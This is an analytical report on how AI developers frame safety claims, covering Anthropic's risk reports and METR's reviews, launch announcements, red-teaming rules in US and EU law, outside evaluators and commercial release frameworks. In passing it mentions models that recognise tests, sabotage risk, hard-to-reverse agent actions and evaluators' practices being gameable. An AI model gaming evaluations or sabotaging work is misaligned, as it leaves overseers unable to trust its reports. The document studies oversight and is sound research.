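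The September sentence may still have been true when Anthropic wrote it, because METR's figures include newer models that the company hadn't released. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low. A customer who took the September summary to mean that the threshold was a long way off would have been wrong within seven weeks.

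### Thresholds without numbers

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses two categories rather than a numerical measure like a twofold acceleration. CB-1 covers models that can help make known weapons, and CB-2 covers those that can help make new ones. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 in CB-1 only. It reasoned that the model differed only modestly from an earlier one, Mythos 5.1, and hadn't improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. These weaknesses limited the model's ability to stand in for scarce human experts.

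It is hard to say what result would have changed that judgement. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams work with the model on scientific scenarios, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of CB-2. thezvi agreed, but asked what higher number would have met the threshold. Unless Anthropic answers that before it runs the test, outsiders can see the results rise from model to model but can't tell how close they are to the threshold.

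Anthropic uses words rather than numbers to describe the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. In July 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said that the company had earlier assessed its model Fable 5 as posing "very low" alignment risk. In September, the company called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". Readers can tell that Anthropic had become more worried, but not by how much. The summary for Opus 5.5 also reports that Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but it doesn't say how long anyone had looked for one.

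### From the system card to the launch announcement

The launch announcement reaches many more people and has a different purpose. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presents safety as one of the improvements customers can expect. The model had the best scores so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which runs it through thousands of simulated scenarios, and was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic added that its alignment testing was broader than before but still had limits, and linked to the system card.

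The system card reports more mixed results. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on computer tasks without the extra safeguards it adds for customers, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In conversations of several turns, it did better than its predecessor on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Its rate of harmless answers to single requests fell slightly, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs.

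All of this is consistent with the announcement. The model also helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate, which many customers want, and the version customers use has the safeguards that the test left out. Anthropic published the bad results in its own document. But a list of improvements includes only the tests on which a model improved, so a customer who reads only the announcement learns that Opus 5.5 is the safest model on one test and may assume it is the safest overall.

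Another sentence in the announcement says that two outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model before its release, but it does not give their results.

### Admitting the limits and promising research

In the 2023 announcements that Spelda and Stritecky cite, companies admit that present methods fall short and promise a research programme. This makes them look both honest and prepared, so admitting a weakness can strengthen their claim to be safe developers.

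OpenAI's announcement of its Superalignment team in July 2023 fits this pattern closely. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no way to control an AI system much smarter than people, and that methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback depend on people being able to supervise the model. It then promised to solve the core technical problems within four years, and to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the work. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would lead the team with Jan Leike. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a person.

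In December 2023 the team published a study of whether a weak model can usefully supervise a stronger one. But in May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported the same month that the team had never received its 20 per cent.

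This case supports Spelda and Stritecky's argument, because OpenAI offered the reassurance publicly and immediately, but delivery was to come later and out of public view. The promise was unusually specific, with a share and a deadline, but nobody outside the company could check it until people left and talked. We can't tell from this case whether regulators or customers had relied on the promise. OpenAI has kept the underlying idea. The Indian Express reports that the company now aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment. The original four-year period ends in July 2027, so the target date is now later and the goal has widened from alignment to AI research in general.

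### How companies write about safety

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) is one of the first empirical studies of this language. De, Lima and Zou searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and had collected the top 25 results for each company by July 2025. The 75 documents were 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages.

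The study uses critical discourse analysis, which examines how language makes an arrangement of power seem normal. The researchers labelled each passage by topic, then by how it made its point. They then compared the patterns across the documents and looked for omissions. Two researchers developed the labels by coding samples separately and comparing the results, and one of them then coded the whole collection.

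De and colleagues distinguish responsibility for preventing harm from accountability, the duty to explain and justify harm that has already happened. The companies wrote at length about responsibility and divided it among themselves, governments and users, but they were vague about who would face consequences when something went wrong. Google advised governments to be cautious about liability for AI systems and to change the general rules only after thorough research had shown that existing law had failed.

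The companies also presented their expertise as a reason to trust them with decisions. OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal with the technology's effects on society, because advocacy alone wouldn't be enough. By this argument, building powerful systems qualifies a company to judge their dangers. The security professionals Bigo describes similarly claim to know the threat better than outsiders do. OpenAI named the members of its safety committee, including its own chief executive, and the former security officials the committee consulted. But companies did not always claim all the authority for themselves. Google also wrote that some uses of AI could change society so much that leaving the standards to companies would be undemocratic.

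Anthropic compared testing models to monitoring radiation at nuclear power stations and flight-testing new aircraft, and Google compared records of safety checks to airline maintenance records. De and colleagues argue that such comparisons make AI seem both dangerous and manageable, and lend legitimacy to the companies that manage it. That is plausible, but the comparisons can also work against the companies. Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft, so a reader who takes the comparison seriously may ask who can take a model out of use. Anthropic made its comparison while arguing that risky industries need evaluations, which also gave critics a standard to hold it to.

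Some of the documents use an admission of ignorance in a way that Spelda and Stritecky's pattern doesn't cover. Around the time of GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it can learn only so much in a laboratory and can't predict every way people will abuse its technology. It concluded that it should release systems gradually and learn from how people use them. In many industries, this kind of uncertainty would be a reason to delay the product. OpenAI's reasoning has some force, since real users expose failures that testers miss and a gradual release limits the damage, but this approach also makes the public part of the test.

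De and colleagues acknowledge that analysing texts can't show whether anybody believed them or what the companies do in private. Their search terms also made documents about responsibility and trust more likely to be included, so the collection doesn't show how often companies discuss these subjects. It also mixes documents from different periods, including OpenAI's Charter from 2018. De and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that the language of participation often hides merely symbolic engagement. Establishing that would require tracking what companies did with the public's contributions. For example, after its survey in 19 countries, OpenAI adopted some of the resulting changes to its Model Spec and rejected others.

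### Terms from safety engineering

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing what the words mean. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. Their main concern is military use, where an official who sees familiar terms may assume that a system meets the familiar standards.

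| Term | In safety engineering and computer security | In AI, according to Khlaaf and West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Freedom from risk that is not tolerable, for one system in one setting | Alignment with human intentions, or control over dangerous capabilities |
| Red teaming | A staged attack to find out whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one | Probing a model for harmful answers, then updating its safeguards |

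An AI system can be safe in the sense measured by tests of alignment and dangerous capabilities, yet unsafe by the standards of safety engineering. A hospital assistant that followed every instruction and had no information about weapons would do well on many of these tests, but a safety engineer would refuse to approve it if it occasionally misread a dose. Khlaaf and West make a similar complaint about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

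Under the engineering definition, somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Khlaaf and West draw here on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. He held that in a democracy, technologists should measure risk and society should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers also grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed. In the table Khlaaf and West reproduce, the lowest grade permits failure in 1 to 10 per cent of cases and the highest in 0.001 to 0.01 per cent.

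AI developers could express some of their results this way. Anthropic's second set of classifiers let through fewer than 5 per cent of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, which would correspond to the lowest grade. A model that passed 10,000 independent tests would have an upper bound on its failure rate of about 0.03 per cent, in the second-highest grade. A real grade requires much more than one test, and attackers don't pick their attempts at random. But unlike a word such as "robust", these figures would let a buyer compare the result with a stated need.

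The best reply to Khlaaf and West is that a general-purpose model has no single setting when its developer releases it. An engineer can analyse the hazards of a hospital assistant, but not of a model that strangers will use for thousands of purposes. Testing for dangerous capabilities has a different and reasonable aim, which is to find out what the worst of those strangers could do with the model. Khlaaf and West accept that systematic safety thinking can improve such tests. Their comparison also makes the older industries look better than they are. The US aviation regulator delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed. Comparing definitions also cannot settle whether the borrowed words mislead officials, because that depends on the officials.

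This reply does not address Khlaaf and West's complaint about who decides. Anthropic chose the threshold for AI-driven acceleration, took the measurements and decided whether the results crossed that threshold. Starr would have had someone else set it.

### Outside evaluators

Companies accused of assessing their own work can invite outsiders to check it. METR, the best documented of these evaluators, runs on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, so it has no fee to lose by criticising a company. It could lose access, however. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter the use of their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR uses the tokens for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

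Other evaluators depend on companies in different ways. Irregular, a start-up that tests how well models can hack, sells its services to the developers whose models it examines. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, but it too needs developers' cooperation to test a model before release. Apollo Research worked with OpenAI on the study of models that recognise tests. In each case the company gains some credibility, sometimes just by naming the evaluator, much as the security professionals Bigo describes gain it from academics.

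METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have been mixed. In March 2026, METR (2026) found the evidence in a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear. Two months later, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the problem was a survey of how employees used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of judging such effects accurately.

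Later figures support METR's doubts about surveys. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees reported that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while the company as a whole was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Some of that gap is real, since one person can work much faster without the whole organisation doing so, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

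For the autumn assessment, METR reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

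Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious if faster development is itself the danger. The removals also mean that the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a favourable answer, but readers still can't examine the evidence.

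Even a well-placed evaluator may not test the exact product that customers get. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Parts of METR's assessment also repeat what Anthropic told it, such as that the model did better than its predecessors on research tasks. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

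### The pledges on embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves AI. He committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators as a first step, without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call to slow down, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it.

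METR's assessment appeared eight weeks later. McCandlish said it was not a result of the pledge, since the work had begun well before the essay and was separate from the embedded evaluators, but he called it a good illustration of why embedding evaluators was a good idea. He also promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress, along with new steps on safety and security. The admission that outsiders couldn't check the evidence came with a promise of more to follow, much as in the announcements of 2023.

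The assessment suggests what the terms for embedded evaluators would need to settle. Access worked fairly well, letting METR conclude that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which nobody could have learned from the public version alone. Publication worked less well. An evaluator inside a company will see more secrets than a visitor, so if the company can remove any non-public information, better access may leave even more of the evidence out of public view. The public would then need to know at least who chose the evaluators, whether the company could dismiss them, and whether they could publish a conclusion the company disliked.

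Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was blunter than the official report. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote that, based on that report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She was free to say so publicly days before Anthropic's filing, and embedded evaluators may or may not have the same freedom.

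### Measuring disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. In the 2025 edition the average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

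The fall overstates how much individual companies changed, because the researchers introduced new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The wide spread in scores is more informative. IBM's score suggests that companies can disclose despite commercial pressure, though a company that sells mainly to other businesses may risk less by disclosing than one competing to build the most capable model.

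The index measures whether a company reports something, not whether the report is accurate or the model is safe. A developer could earn points by describing a weak test in full, or lose them by withholding strong evidence for a good reason, such as preventing the spread of instructions for a biological attack.

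## How red teaming entered law and government policy

Companies were red-teaming language models and publishing the results before any government asked them to. In 2023, voluntary commitments in the United States and then a presidential order included red teaming, and the European Union wrote it into law in 2024. The terms of these documents differ. A government can require a company to run tests, report them, let outsiders check its work or reach a stated result. A company that only has to test and report may still release a model that did badly on the tests.

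### The commitments of July 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, which published them as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023). Some of the commitments extended earlier promises about testing and red teaming, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Companies Commit to White House's Call for Secure and Trusted AI*. The first commitment was to have employees and outsiders red-team new models for misuse, harm to society and dangers to national security. The companies also promised to publish reports on major new models, including the results of adversarial testing.

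The companies agreed that robust red teaming was essential for successful products, public confidence in AI and protection against national security threats. Spelda and Stritecky argue that the same routines served both commercial and security purposes, and here the companies and the government openly said much the same.

Neither the companies nor the administration treated red teaming as enough. The companies acknowledged that systems may have weaknesses "even after robust red-teaming", and promised rewards to outsiders who found them. They also accepted that evaluating models was still an open area of science. The administration called the companies' commitments a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

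The commitments about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others already on the market. People using those existing models therefore gained no promise about them, and a company whose next model only matched GPT-4 could skip the tests without breaking its word.

### The executive order of October 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report their training plans, their protections against theft, the results of red-team tests and what they had done in response. The term covered large general-purpose models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to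 security, the economy or public health. Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence.

At first the duty covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A senior official told CIO Dive that, to their understanding, the main threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market". Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) noted that agencies could later change the technical conditions to cover more models.

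The Secretary had 90 days to impose the reporting duty, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, had 270 days to write guidelines on red teaming. For the six months or so in between, companies had to report any tests they had conducted on four subjects. A company that had never tested for one of these dangers had no result to report. The four subjects closely match the list that companies had accepted in July:

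| Subject | Commitments, July 2023 | Interim reports under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological | Biological |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities |
| Use of tools | Including control of physical systems | Influencing real or virtual events |
| Copying | Self-replication | Self-replication or propagation |
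| Society | Bias and discrimination | Not listed |

The resemblance suggests that the order's drafters worked from the commitments, or that both lists had a common source. The order's list omits only bias, although the order's definition of red teaming mentions discriminatory outputs and civil rights is one of its eight principles. Official attention had therefore begun to narrow towards security before Britain or the United States renamed its safety institute.

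### Did the order accept red teaming as sufficient?

The wording of Biden's executive order doesn't support Spelda and Stritecky's claim that it "accepted LLMs' alignment and red teaming to be sufficient for AI safety". A model counted as dual-use even if the developer had added safeguards to stop users exploiting its dangerous capabilities. If Biden had thought alignment training sufficient, he could have exempted well-trained models from the reporting duty.

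Besides red teaming, the order called for monitoring after release and new guidance on evaluating and auditing dangerous capabilities. The Department of Energy had to build its own testing tools. The Department of Homeland Security had to study how AI might help people make weapons and recommend rules, including requirements for evaluations and guardrails. A government that demands test results and builds its own tests has not thereby accepted that the results it receives are correct.

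Still, the order partly supports Spelda and Stritecky's argument. NIST was to help developers conduct red-team tests "to enable deployment of safe, secure, and trustworthy systems", which assumes that such tests can do this. Companies were to describe measures such as "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests", though the reporting duty didn't mention alignment training. A developer could meet that requirement just by retraining its model on the prompts it had failed. The reporting rules also set no pass mark and gave nobody the power to stop a release after a bad result.

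Biden therefore accepted red teaming as a main source of evidence and let each developer decide whether its own evidence was good enough. This conceded less than Spelda and Stritecky describe, but it still let the company selling a model decide whether to release it.

Their two descriptions of the order are also hard to reconcile. They first cite it as an example of policymakers demanding safety guarantees, and later as an example of policymakers accepting methods that can't provide them. Both could be true if officials mistook the tests for guarantees, but the order's statement of policy says only that testing will "help ensure" that systems work as intended. President Trump rescinded the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it, so there was little time to see how the government would respond to a worrying report.

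### The EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations in training, a tenth of Biden's main threshold. The law requires developers to evaluate these models by state-of-the-art methods, including conducting and documenting adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

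An annex to the Act requires the technical documentation to describe any adversarial testing, such as red teaming, and any changes to the model, such as alignment and fine-tuning. Both methods that Spelda and Stritecky discuss therefore appear in binding law, so the Act is stronger evidence than the executive order that officials adopted them. But it is no stronger evidence that officials thought the methods were sufficient, because developers who describe them still have a separate duty to reduce the risks.

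The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It comes closest to requiring a result, because developers who sign it promise to go ahead with a model only if it meets their own written criteria for acceptable risk. They also agree to have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified.

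Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it has the staff and expertise, the Commission can therefore run its own tests instead of relying on the company's.

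### American rules in 2026

Some US states have passed laws on frontier AI safety, though Congress has not. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but they do not have to hire any. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it regulates safety claims directly. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

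President Trump took a different approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order, which he signed on 2 June 2026, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Yet Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it his administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. Under the order, the government asks companies to let it examine a new model for up to 30 days before they give the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

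According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency had to design classified tests of how well models can hack and decide how capable a model must be to fall under the scheme. Participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

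| Measure | Must the developer test? | Must it report? | Do outsiders check? | Must the model reach a set result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments, July 2023 | Promised | Promised, to the public | Promised | No |
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Not expressly | Yes, to the government | Not required | No |
| EU Act and Code | Yes | Yes, to the Commission | Under the Code, with exceptions | Under the Code, one the developer sets |
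| California's SB 53 | Must publish its approach | Yes, a public summary | Must disclose their role | No |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | No, agencies do the testing | No public report | Yes, if the developer agrees | No |

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). External audits would go beyond anything in Biden's reporting rules. But the accord is voluntary, so much depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may publish, as with the companies' pledges on embedded evaluators.

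### Why governments chose red teaming

The order of events fits the view that companies led and governments followed. Developers had already adopted red teaming when they promised to continue it, and the Biden administration asked for the results. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft of Trump's later order gave the government up to 90 days with a new model and that some industry officials wanted 14. The final version allowed 30. This is some evidence that companies lobbied over the terms of testing, but not that they chose the method.

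The best record of what companies wanted from red teaming is the set of comments NIST received when it asked the public how to carry out Biden's order. Feffer and colleagues analysed the comments and found that most came from individuals and civil society groups. Many of the individuals were angry about the use of artists' work as training data and said little about testing. Small companies often advertised their products, while larger ones described their own methods and recommended rules.

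Some companies objected to the vagueness of the term. Google complained that people used "red-teaming" as a catch-all for many kinds of safety testing, and even firms with red-teaming experience asked NIST for concrete guidance. OpenAI and Mozilla, among others, wanted NIST to distinguish between testing a model and testing the whole product built around it. This is evidence against the idea that the industry kept the term vague on purpose, although a company can dislike a vague standard and still benefit from it.

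Companies and civil society groups disagreed about the role of outsiders in testing. Google argued that rules should call for external red teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", but did not explain how to judge feasibility. Intel wanted to start with technical experts and bring in specialists from other fields as needed. Mozilla wanted independent audits, and the non-profit Center for AI Safety wanted testers representative of the product's expected users.

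Google also argued that companies needn't publish most of the weaknesses they found. It made exceptions for weaknesses that required users to act, such as by installing an update, and for those that an attacker had already exploited in a way that affected users.

These comments show that large companies tried to keep control over who tests and who sees the results. Feffer and colleagues did not trace which comments influenced NIST's guidance, so they can't establish how far the companies succeeded. The comments also came after Biden had signed the order, so they can't explain why his officials chose red teaming.

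Borrowing from cybersecurity probably made red teaming easier to adopt. Biden's definition used computer security terms, and the July commitments included rewards like those software companies pay for reported bugs. Google, Meta and the RAND Corporation all urged NIST to learn from cybersecurity. Google also asked that developers have time to fix a weakness before anyone reported it. This makes sense for ordinary software, but waiting until a language model is fully repaired could delay the report indefinitely. Reporting confidentially to a government, as Biden required, informs someone outside the company without giving attackers instructions.

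Officials also had few alternatives. No agency had a standard test for a general-purpose model in 2023, and Biden ordered several to develop benchmarks and testing facilities. Spelda and Stritecky themselves say it is "perhaps understandable" that product development came to count as a safe practice, since no method could give dependable guarantees.

These explanations are compatible, and only drafts of the order or testimony from the people who wrote it could show how much each contributed. On the published evidence, familiarity and the lack of alternatives seem enough to explain why officials chose red teaming. Company influence may better explain why developers kept so much control over the tests and what the public learns from them.

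### AI as a matter of national security

Governments have their own reasons for treating AI as a security issue, such as rivalry with China and fear of weapons. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), an article in *Revista de Estudios Sociales*, examines 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. In their account, a danger presented as a threat has an identifiable enemy and seems to justify urgent, exceptional measures, while one presented as a risk is more diffuse, and officials manage it through continuing precautions.

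The researchers labelled passages using 30 categories and compared how often each category appeared. In Biden's order, 20.3 per cent of the labels concerned regulation and 1.6 per cent militarisation. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 3.3 per cent concerned regulation and 10.7 per cent militarisation, and the report mentioned China 696 times. The researchers concluded that an institution's mandate influences how it presents AI. That is believable but unsurprising, since a commission on national security has good reason to write about rivals and armed forces. They also suspected that the president's politics mattered, but found too few documents to tell.

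Treating AI as a national threat can help or harm other countries. If a government makes developers block help with biological weapons to protect its own citizens, people in other countries become safer too. But a government that wants to beat a rival may take less care and find it harder to reach agreements. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore prefer to manage AI through ordinary regulation. They say that Biden's reporting duty could easily count as normal politics, because drug and aircraft makers have similar obligations. The comparison holds for what companies had to report, but Biden used a defence law to impose the duty.

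According to the Congressional Research Service, the Trump administration later required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. This more exceptional measure resembles the Copenhagen School's idea of security much more closely than anything in Spelda and Stritecky's account, because a government overrode a company's decision that a model was safe enough to offer.

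Britain and the United States also renamed the bodies that test models. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

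Despite its new name, the British institute still studies how models behave as well as what criminals could do with them, as its 2026 study of cheating shows. But official testers now look for fewer kinds of harm. The American commitments of 2023 included bias alongside weapons and hacking, whereas the classified tests in Trump's 2026 order concern only hacking. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models reflect human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack.

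The agencies that test models may also want to use them. Three days after signing the 2026 order, Trump directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Defence and intelligence officials therefore have reason to look hard for flaws in models they will depend on, but also to want access quickly.

European rules cover more risks. Under the Code of Practice, every signatory must assess four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But Article 55 concerns large-scale harm, and a single bad answer about medicine would rarely qualify.

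Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure what "safety" means in official documents from the EU, the United States and China. They scored pairs of words on how strongly they tend to appear near each other, from zero for unrelated words to one for words that always occur together. The word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.52) and "robustness" in the American texts (0.38). In the Chinese texts, the word most closely tied to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability" (0.24).

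The American result rests on very little text and could come from a single mention of "robustness". Guo and Zhang counted words in overlapping 15-word windows, so one mention can appear in 15 windows, and "robustness" appears in exactly 15. The European result is much firmer because "health" appears in 975 windows, which requires at least 65 mentions. Guo and Zhang also acknowledge that policy documents may differ from what officials do in practice.

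They conclude that the three governments regulate fundamentally different things under the same word, which makes coordination practically impossible. That goes too far, because the EU's Code and Biden's order both deal with large general-purpose models that might help someone build a weapon or break into a computer, and one well-designed test could inform regulators on both sides of the Atlantic. But "safety" covers different harms in different places. A model might do well in a classified American hacking test and still give biased answers or wrong doses, and a customer who knew only that the government had examined it could not tell whether it had either problem.

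## How safety claims support commercial release

A developer earns money from a model only once customers can use it. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Safety work makes a model usable, gives the developer grounds for releasing it, and determines which customers get which functions. It may also reassure buyers and investors, though the evidence for that is much thinner.

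### Making a model that people will pay for

Alignment training makes models more useful, so it brings in revenue whether or not anyone believes the safety claims. OpenAI's contractors greatly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 without this training, and companies cite the same training when they call a model aligned.

Safety and usefulness still overlap. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values and made faithfulness to human intent the foundation, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Under the new version, a model should work out what users, developers and OpenAI want instead of following instructions literally. This is a sensible safety aim, because an agent that takes instructions too literally can do damage, and customers want the same thing from an assistant. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet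 fully reflect the document.

Customers also supply material for further training. Collecting preferences in an accountable way is difficult and expensive, and Spelda and Stritecky say this is why commercial chatbots have interfaces that gather them from customers as they use the product. This feedback probably improves the product more than its safety, because users choose the answer they like, and a user who asked for something dangerous may well like the harmful answer better.

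This is the best-documented way that safety work produces revenue, but the revenue comes from the method rather than any claim about it.

### Turning test results into permission to release

A safety framework sets out which capabilities worry a developer and which safeguards it will need if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas of capability, including biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. The release of GPT-6 Astra followed roughly these steps:

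1. **First assessment.** In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework.
2. **Further tests.** On 1 September it concluded that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover security holes nobody knew about and work out how to use them against many well-defended targets, with no human directing every stage.
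3. **Safeguards.** The rating meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards than OpenAI's earlier models.
4. **Release.** OpenAI announced that it would soon release the model broadly, with its most powerful cyber functions restricted at first.

The highest danger rating therefore led to a release with conditions. In OpenAI's favour, the framework may have given the public protections it would otherwise have lacked. But the case also fits Spelda and Stritecky's argument, because a familiar routine of testing and safeguarding made it look orderly to sell a model that can break into well-protected systems. Which view is right depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company that wants to sell the model decides whether they are.

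Anthropic decides in a similar way. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. In its share prospectus, Anthropic described release decisions as judgement calls. It said it couldn't guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify the capabilities to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

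Safety frameworks can still make companies do things they might otherwise have put off. Anthropic (2026) says its policy pushed it to develop the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, because it needed them to meet its own standard for more capable models. This is the company's own account, but thezvi, a critic of the policy, also accepts that it led to modestly stronger safeguards.

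### Selling one model at several levels of access

A company that finds a dangerous capability in a model can still sell the model to everyone while restricting that capability. Anthropic's policy has allowed this since October 2024. The 2024 version required a model on general release to withstand intensive red teaming, but allowed Anthropic to rely on access controls and monitoring instead for company staff, safety testers and sufficiently trusted users. The current version still allows Anthropic to exempt trusted users from the classifiers.

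Claude Fable and Claude Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so Anthropic needs to train the model only once to offer versions to customers with different needs. OpenAI made a similar division within GPT-6 Astra, reserving the strongest cyber functions for trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

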